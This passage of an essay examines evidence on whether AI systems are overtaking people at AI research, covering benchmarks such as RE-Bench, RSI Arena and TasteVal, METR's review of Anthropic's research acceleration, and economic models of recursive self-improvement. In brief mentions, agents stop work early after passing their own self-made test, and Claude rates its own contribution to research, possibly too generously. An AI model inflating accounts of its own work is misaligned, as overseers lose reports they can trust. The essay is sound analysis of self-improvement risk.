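But the programs that can search so freely are no longer narrow. NASNet's controller could only design image classifiers, while the models behind AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch can also write essays and answer legal questions. This general ability seems to help with the search. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from a language model and did no better with a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better as its language models improve. Early architecture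 search showed that a program with no other abilities can design a good network, but the field has since broadened its searches by using much more general models.

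## How AI agents score on AI research compared with other work

The best architecture searches now run on models that can also do many other kinds of work. If AI is going to overtake people at AI research before other work, today's models should already compare better with human researchers than with people in most other desk jobs. Several groups have compared AI with human researchers since 2024, but good comparisons for other jobs are harder to find.

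### Engineering tasks with a fixed score

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems and scored the solutions automatically. The best agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts gained more from extra time and scored higher when both had 32 hours. The models behind those agents are now long out of date, but the result still shows that the length of a test can determine whether agents or humans score higher.

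Similar caution applies to Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. In April 2026, Claude made the code 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. But the human figure stops at 4 times, and because speed-ups multiply, a speed-up 13 times larger doesn't mean 13 times the skill. Making code 4 times faster takes two doublings of its speed, and making it 52 times faster takes 5.7. A person who kept finding doublings at the same rate would reach 52 times in about 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder to find, so a real person would probably take longer or get stuck.

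OpenAI ran a related test on GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. The test appears in the AI self-improvement section of the models' safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). As Zvi's newsletter thezvi describes it, the model tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. Another newsletter, therandomarchivist, reports in *2027* that Astra cut the time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%.

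In other words, Astra made training 1.75 times as fast and Sol made it 1.17 times as fast. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 52, because the companies used different starting code, and inefficient code is easier to speed up. Karpathy's agent, for example, cut training time by only 11% on code that an expert had already tuned. OpenAI's percentages measure how much each model sped up the starting code, so they show that Astra is much better than Sol at this task, but not whether either model beats a skilled engineer.

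OpenAI gave Astra, but not Sol, its "High" rating for self-improvement. It also used four other tests, in which a model must find out why a research experiment failed, write a faster kernel, improve a trained model through further training, and build a model that makes predictions from competition data. OpenAI sets the goal in every test, so none of them shows whether a model can decide what to work on.

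### Turning a base model into an assistant

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a much larger part of building a model than speeding up a program. The agents had to turn a base model, which had only learned to predict text, into an assistant that people would find useful.

Ten agents took part, each running on a different company's model. They all started from the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model. Each agent had 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 for its own model calls, and most had six days. The agents chose the training data, wrote the code and decided which version to submit.

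Nvidia had already turned the same base model into an assistant, which gave Huang and colleagues a human-made product for comparison. For each benchmark, they measured how far an agent's model had moved from the base model's score towards Nvidia's:

100 × (agent's score − base score) / (Nvidia's score − base score)

If the base model scored 20, Nvidia's assistant 60 and an agent's model 50, the agent would have closed 75% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks. The weakest agent closed 32%. Only 10 of the 120 scores beat Nvidia's.

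People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Nvidia's assistant was rated above Astra's, by 1,182 to 1,161, but people tended to prefer long answers with a lot of formatting. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for this preference, the two assistants were almost level, with Nvidia's at 1,094 and Astra's at 1,095.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the adjusted gap to Nvidia in the human ratings, though benchmark scores hardly changed. In a final round, Nvidia's assistant still won 39 of 65 direct contests with Astra's and lost 18.

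This is impressive for agents that had no human help with data or code, but the comparison with Nvidia's team was unequal. Nvidia's team did not work under the agents' limits, and the agents could use training data that people had already built, most often Tülu 3, from Nathan Lambert's team. The experiment shows that an AI agent can do most of this job, but it does not show that an agent would beat a human team given the same six days and chips.

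Some agents also made poor decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 hours of chip time unused, because its assistant had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test the agent had written itself. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its assistant on long chains of reasoning. The assistant scored 66.7 on a mathematics competition, compared with 21.7 for Nvidia's, which ran without its reasoning mode. But voters ranked Muse Spark's assistant eighth of the ten, partly because its reasoning sometimes used up the space it had for an answer.

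### Measuring research taste on its own

An agent in RSI Arena had to choose experiments and also write the code for them, so a weak assistant could result from bad ideas or from bugs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these skills. It contains eight research problems on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist harmful requests. The AI under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

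Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem. They had the same coding AI and the same limits, but chose their experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached 2.30. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the figure is very uncertain, but the whole interval is above the human level of 1. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human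 run.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to surpass people at choosing experiments. The people were strong researchers, but only a few worked on each problem, and the best of a few experts may be well below the best in the world.

The estimated rate of improvement on TasteVal depends heavily on the measure. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each run by its final result, with a weak starting solution at 0 and the expert's solution at 1. On this measure, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of acceleration.

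Both answers can be right, because extra compute usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the expert scores 1 after 40 hours, and each further doubling of compute would add 0.1. A model with a multiplier of 2 achieves in 40 hours what the expert would achieve in 80, so it scores 1.1. A multiplier of 4 gives 1.2, and a multiplier of 8 gives 1.3, which is only 30% above the expert's score.

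The multiplier is probably more useful to a company that is short of compute, and it is closer to the AI Futures Project's definition of taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The final score is a better guide to how good the resulting design would be. The three-month doubling time is based on only about nine months of new models, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

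### Judgement that TasteVal does not capture

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model in TasteVal its problem, so the scores do not measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. Solutions to these problems can also be scored quickly and reliably, which is often not true in real research. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. No experts tried the harder version, and their performance might have fallen just as much.

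Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI judge sort 540 of the models' solutions by whether they tuned a known method, combined several, significantly changed one or invented something new. The judge found no inventions among these solutions or about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

The experts did not invent anything either, so the agents' results do not confirm that AI can search through designs but cannot think of new kinds. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% changed one. Forty hours of chip time on a problem somebody else chose may be too little for invention, in which case the test cannot show whether people are better at it.

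The experts had better scientific habits. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which made luck easier to mistake for progress. But newer models use a long time limit better than the agents in RE-Bench did. After 30 hours of chip time, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still produced a better solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

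Good researchers can also save compute by predicting the results of experiments, like the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's anecdote. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same runs. A crude baseline is to guess that each score will equal the previous one. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than a three-month doubling time suggests, although the two figures measure different things.

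Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% does not show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly.

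A fairer comparison would include decisions that researchers got right as well as ones they got wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The systems beat human experts in some cases, but they were judging ideas that somebody else had supplied.

### Two research questions without a score

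Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the character of the data fed to a model that works with tables.

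An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then scored the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The research team had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

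The agents' main problem was deciding what to do with their results. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But they rejected ideas after small, weak tests and settled for something less interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never found a new one, although it had about 110 hours left. It concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

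The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of redesigning their experiments or starting again, as they needed to. This suggests that AI can sometimes recognise weak research before it can produce strong research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would also have rejected a good one.

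The agents also followed instructions and managed resources poorly. Each finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but again made no new contribution.

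Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not impartial. They knew AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The experiment also had no human control. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a typical researcher might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. The team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some of its leading members already doubted that runaway self-improvement was close. It published the expert reviews so that others could check its interpretation.

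The results of the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Opus 4.8 failed both research questions, and it also scored slightly below the experts in TasteVal, where another AI did its coding. Both results suggest that the model's research taste lagged behind its engineering, although its TasteVal confidence interval includes the human level. Opus 5.5 has since passed the experts at choosing experiments for a set problem with a clear score. It might also do better on open questions, where a researcher has to recognise that a whole approach is failing, but Kirgis and colleagues tested only older models.

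Some of the agents' failures would also hurt them in other jobs. An agent that forgets its instructions or gives up on a plan too early would probably do a long audit badly. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

But a similar agent, running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app without help. AI therefore completed a commercial software project before it could complete a good research paper, the reverse of the order the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is loose, because an app only has to work, while a conference paper has to add something new.

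### Scores on other work

The leading models do well on many tests of other cognitive work. The table gives recent results that OpenAI reported for its own models on six of these tests. OpenAI published the OSWorld 2.0 figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and the last four rows come from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| Test | Type of work | Result |
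|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many academic fields | GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% with tools |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Finding figures in spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra answers 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 |
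| GDPval v2 | Long projects in consulting, finance and design | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Legal work based on several documents | GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 |

These results show that models are improving at office work as well as AI research. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored only 65.7%. But each figure in the table is either a share of questions or a comparison with another AI, so none shows how a competent analyst or lawyer would do on the same assignments.

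On some tests, it is even unclear which humans to compare AI with. Nobody is an expert in every subject on Humanity's Last Exam, so a score of 57.2% might be far higher than any one person could get but lower than a panel of specialists could.

The scoring rules also make a large difference. Astra's 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent counts only questions that it answered correctly in all five attempts. If all the questions were equally difficult, Astra would have to be right on about 91% of single attempts, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, it would be right on 62.5% of single attempts. On Harvey LAB-AA, one serious factual error reduces the score for a whole assignment to zero, so a model could do most of the work well and still have a low pass rate.

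### What would show which comes first

AI's results on TasteVal and OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared directly, so they don't show that AI is further ahead in AI research. In TasteVal, AI is at 2.3 times the expert level, which measures how quickly a model reaches an expert's score. In OSWorld 2.0, it completes 72.6% of the tasks, a figure that depends on how difficult the test's designers made them. If they had added harder tasks, the percentage would have fallen without any change in the model.

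Rates of improvement are also hard to compare between fields because they depend on what is measured. The same TasteVal runs give a doubling time of 3.0 months when measured by compute and 14.6 months when measured by final results. Comparing the 3.0-month figure for AI research with a rate based on final scores for legal work could make progress in research look much faster, even if models were improving equally in both.

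Jaffe and Sherburn partly avoid this problem by plotting the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of a model's general capability. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7 points on the index. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. Models are therefore gaining more experimental taste per point of general capability than before, as one would expect if they were improving faster at AI research than at other work. However, the index does not show where a typical worker or a top expert would score, so a model's taste could be rising quickly while still being further from the human level than its office work.

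OpenAI's two November models also suggest that skill at AI research can differ from general capability. thezvi observes that the gap between Astra and Sol is very small on OpenAI's own version of the index, and IBTimes UK reports that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. Yet Astra cut training time by almost three times as much as Sol did. Models with similar general scores can therefore differ greatly on at least one research task, though a single task is weak evidence about successor design as a whole.

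To test directly which ability comes first, researchers could compare the same AI model with people in many professions. In each profession, the model and a representative sample of workers would do the same assignments with the same time and budget, and experts would grade the work without knowing who had done it. If the model outperformed 95% of AI researchers but only 40% of accountants, lawyers and other office workers, it would be well ahead in AI research. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether AI surpassed human researchers before it reached human-level general ability.

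Testing the strong version of the hypothesis would also require evaluating AI systems on whole research projects, because a system can outperform humans on every short task and still fail to combine the results into a better model.

The assignments would have to reflect what people in each job do. TasteVal uses research problems that a program can score quickly, which probably favours AI. If the legal assignments took months and depended on knowing the client, AI might look better at research only because the research test was easier. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons between people and AI as one way to measure the automation of AI research. They note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that an AI with a high score may not make a real company much more productive.

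Such comparisons take a lot of work but would not be very expensive by the standards of AI companies. At $9,123 per attempt, 24 human attempts at TasteVal's problems would cost about $220,000. Doing the same in 20 other professions would cost about $4.4 million if their experts charged similar rates.

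## What is known from inside the AI companies

Tests such as TasteVal compare AI with researchers on set problems, but they don't measure how much sooner a company gets its next model by using AI. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't answer that question. On CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. This shows that they can reproduce published research, but not whether the companies' own research has become faster.

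Most evidence on that question has come from the companies themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### What METR could see

Four METR researchers worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

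Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, and figures for compute, staff, code written and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

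In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on information they couldn't see.

### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

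Including unreleased models changes this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training Anthropic completed between July and October. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Later models would then stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas they would keep moving further above it if progress had become faster. The newer models made a lasting acceleration look more likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

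The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Difficulty matters because a benchmark score only counts the tasks a model solves, so the same rise in score can reflect a small or a large improvement. Suppose one model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and the next solves 90. The improvement is small if the extra ten tasks are only slightly harder than the first 80, and large if they are far harder.

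METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. According to Zvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

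### Why the index may overstate the gain

The AECI measures performance on tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that this could exaggerate the real improvement. Such tasks are also the easiest for companies to train on with reinforcement learning. A company might spend a year building thousands of new training tasks that a program can score. Its models could then improve twice as fast on the index without getting better any faster at choosing research questions, the skill that matters most for leading a research programme.

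Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make that period a poor baseline. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, progress would be 1.9 times as fast as before. But if the normal pace was 13 points a year, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

METR says it could be underestimating the acceleration instead, if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds progress up further.

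### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

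This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace. AI's help therefore accounts for about 38% of current progress (0.72 / 1.9).

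On these figures, Anthropic hasn't reached Bostrom's crossover, the point at which an AI system's own actions drive most of its improvement. If the true acceleration were 3 times, AI's share would be about 53%, but even that would include work that people directed.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that increase. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them by clicking an emoji.

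Even if the employees are right, a person can work much faster without the company getting its next model much sooner. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 46% of the process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the effect METR attributes to AI. Nobody has measured the 46%, so the calculation shows only that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company.

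Some of the extra work may also be less valuable. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now test many more. In a survey of AI use that May, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value because people may use AI to quickly do extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

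In a July discussion of Anthropic's code output, METR (2026) raised the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times faster at writing code that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. At 5%, 20 of these programs would be worth one normal program.

### Redactions and Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap".

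This is a reasonable concern, but it means readers have to trust METR. The nonprofit relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while depending on its cooperation. Anthropic could refuse METR access next time.

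In May, however, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, because other evidence supported it.

In a second November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

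According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. After reading the public version, she thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

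Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2 in the public version of its August report. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

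McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The company gave part of the answer on 10 November in a filing for its planned stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

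The day before, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the new model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's is about a single model, while the other is about where the company's research is heading.

### The companies' own counts of automated work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its research AI does. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People may still supervise work that Claude leads, so the 26% does not measure how much Claude did unattended.

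Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, 26% is too high. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a large rise in six months, but a newer model might rate the work differently from an older one. People could check this by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's answers.

Work led by Claude probably can't explain most of the speed-up that METR found. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the research would have taken people. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did its part instantly, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and less by contributing on its own.

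In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

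The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. On his reading, OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real research tasks had stayed near 15 minutes. An 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

A system could do several days' work and still have a horizon of only 15 minutes, because the two claims involve different amounts of human help. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting through each 15 minutes without a fatal mistake. It would finish an hour's work 41% of the time and four hours' work about 3% of the time. If a person could catch and correct its mistakes along the way, it might finish much longer tasks. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed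 successfully.

Real models don't fail at a constant rate, and some long tasks are easy for them. Still, if Naam is right, OpenAI's agents had become more useful without becoming much more reliable when working alone. A company could get a lot of extra research from agents like these, but it would need people to supervise them.

### A large speed-up with people still choosing the direction

In October 2026 the research organisation RAND found that no AI system disclosed by then designed its own successor. Companies could have undisclosed systems that do, and Anthropic had models that the public hadn't seen. But METR examined the records for those models, and McCandlish summarises its findings as showing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings are weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

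The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects people to keep control of the direction of its research for now. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company.

Anthropic probably did not have a superhuman AI researcher in October 2026, because it still seemed to need people for the most important contributions to training.

The study doesn't show whether AI will reach that point before it reaches human-level general ability. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving across many kinds of well-specified tasks, so the acceleration it found affects general ability as well as research. If AI assistants can double the pace of progress while people lead the work, models might be able to do most office jobs before they can lead research. But faster progress could also give them the research judgement they lack. METR didn't compare AI's effect on researchers with its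 effect on accountants or lawyers.

In an analysis that Anthropic also redacted, METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

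## Whether superhuman designers would bring rapid capability growth

An AI that designed better successors than any human team would not necessarily set off runaway growth. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But even superhuman designers could take longer to find each improvement than the last, if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than their ability to find them.

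*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean runaway growth, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay the same. In the paper's models, automating all of AI research would not guarantee this.

### A successor has to be a better designer

For capability growth to compound, each successor must be better at designing AI systems than the system that designed it. Google's NASNet search produced an image classifier that could not run the next search, so it could not start this kind of growth. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helps to train them, so it can contribute to its own successors, but a 1% cut in training time does very little to make the next Gemini a better designer.

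Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain in which better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% better at AI research, and that a model 1% better at AI research finds improvements 0.8% faster. The strength of the chain is the product of the two elasticities, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For NASNet, the first elasticity was zero, so the product was zero no matter how well the classifier worked.

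Only the skills that help with AI research appear in this product. A model could therefore keep improving its successors' research skills while their legal drafting improved slowly, perhaps because good legal data was scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it mainly in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. That would fit the order the hypothesis predicts, at least for parts of AI research. But if a narrow system found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples, a possibility Cotra raised, the acceleration would quickly broaden.

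A feedback loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Once AI has made one part of training very efficient, the parts it can't improve limit any further gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

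In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' quick gains followed by a near stop are what a growth spurt would look like, though their results came from a single run and another might have gone further.

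### A model of the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain runaway growth with an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes less or more than twice as many papers as the one before.

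Economists describe the same process with an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is the level of the software, measured by how much research AI can do per chip, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

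Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software, A^(−β) × L^λ. If L stays the same, growth slows as A rises, because the easy ideas have gone. But once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to:

A^(λ−β)

The returns parameter, r, is λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

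The arithmetic is simplest when β is 1, because r then equals λ and the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). If r is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Total for ten doublings |
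|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37 days | 69 days | 195 days | 909 days |
| 1.0 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 26 days | 17 days | 9 days | 174 days |

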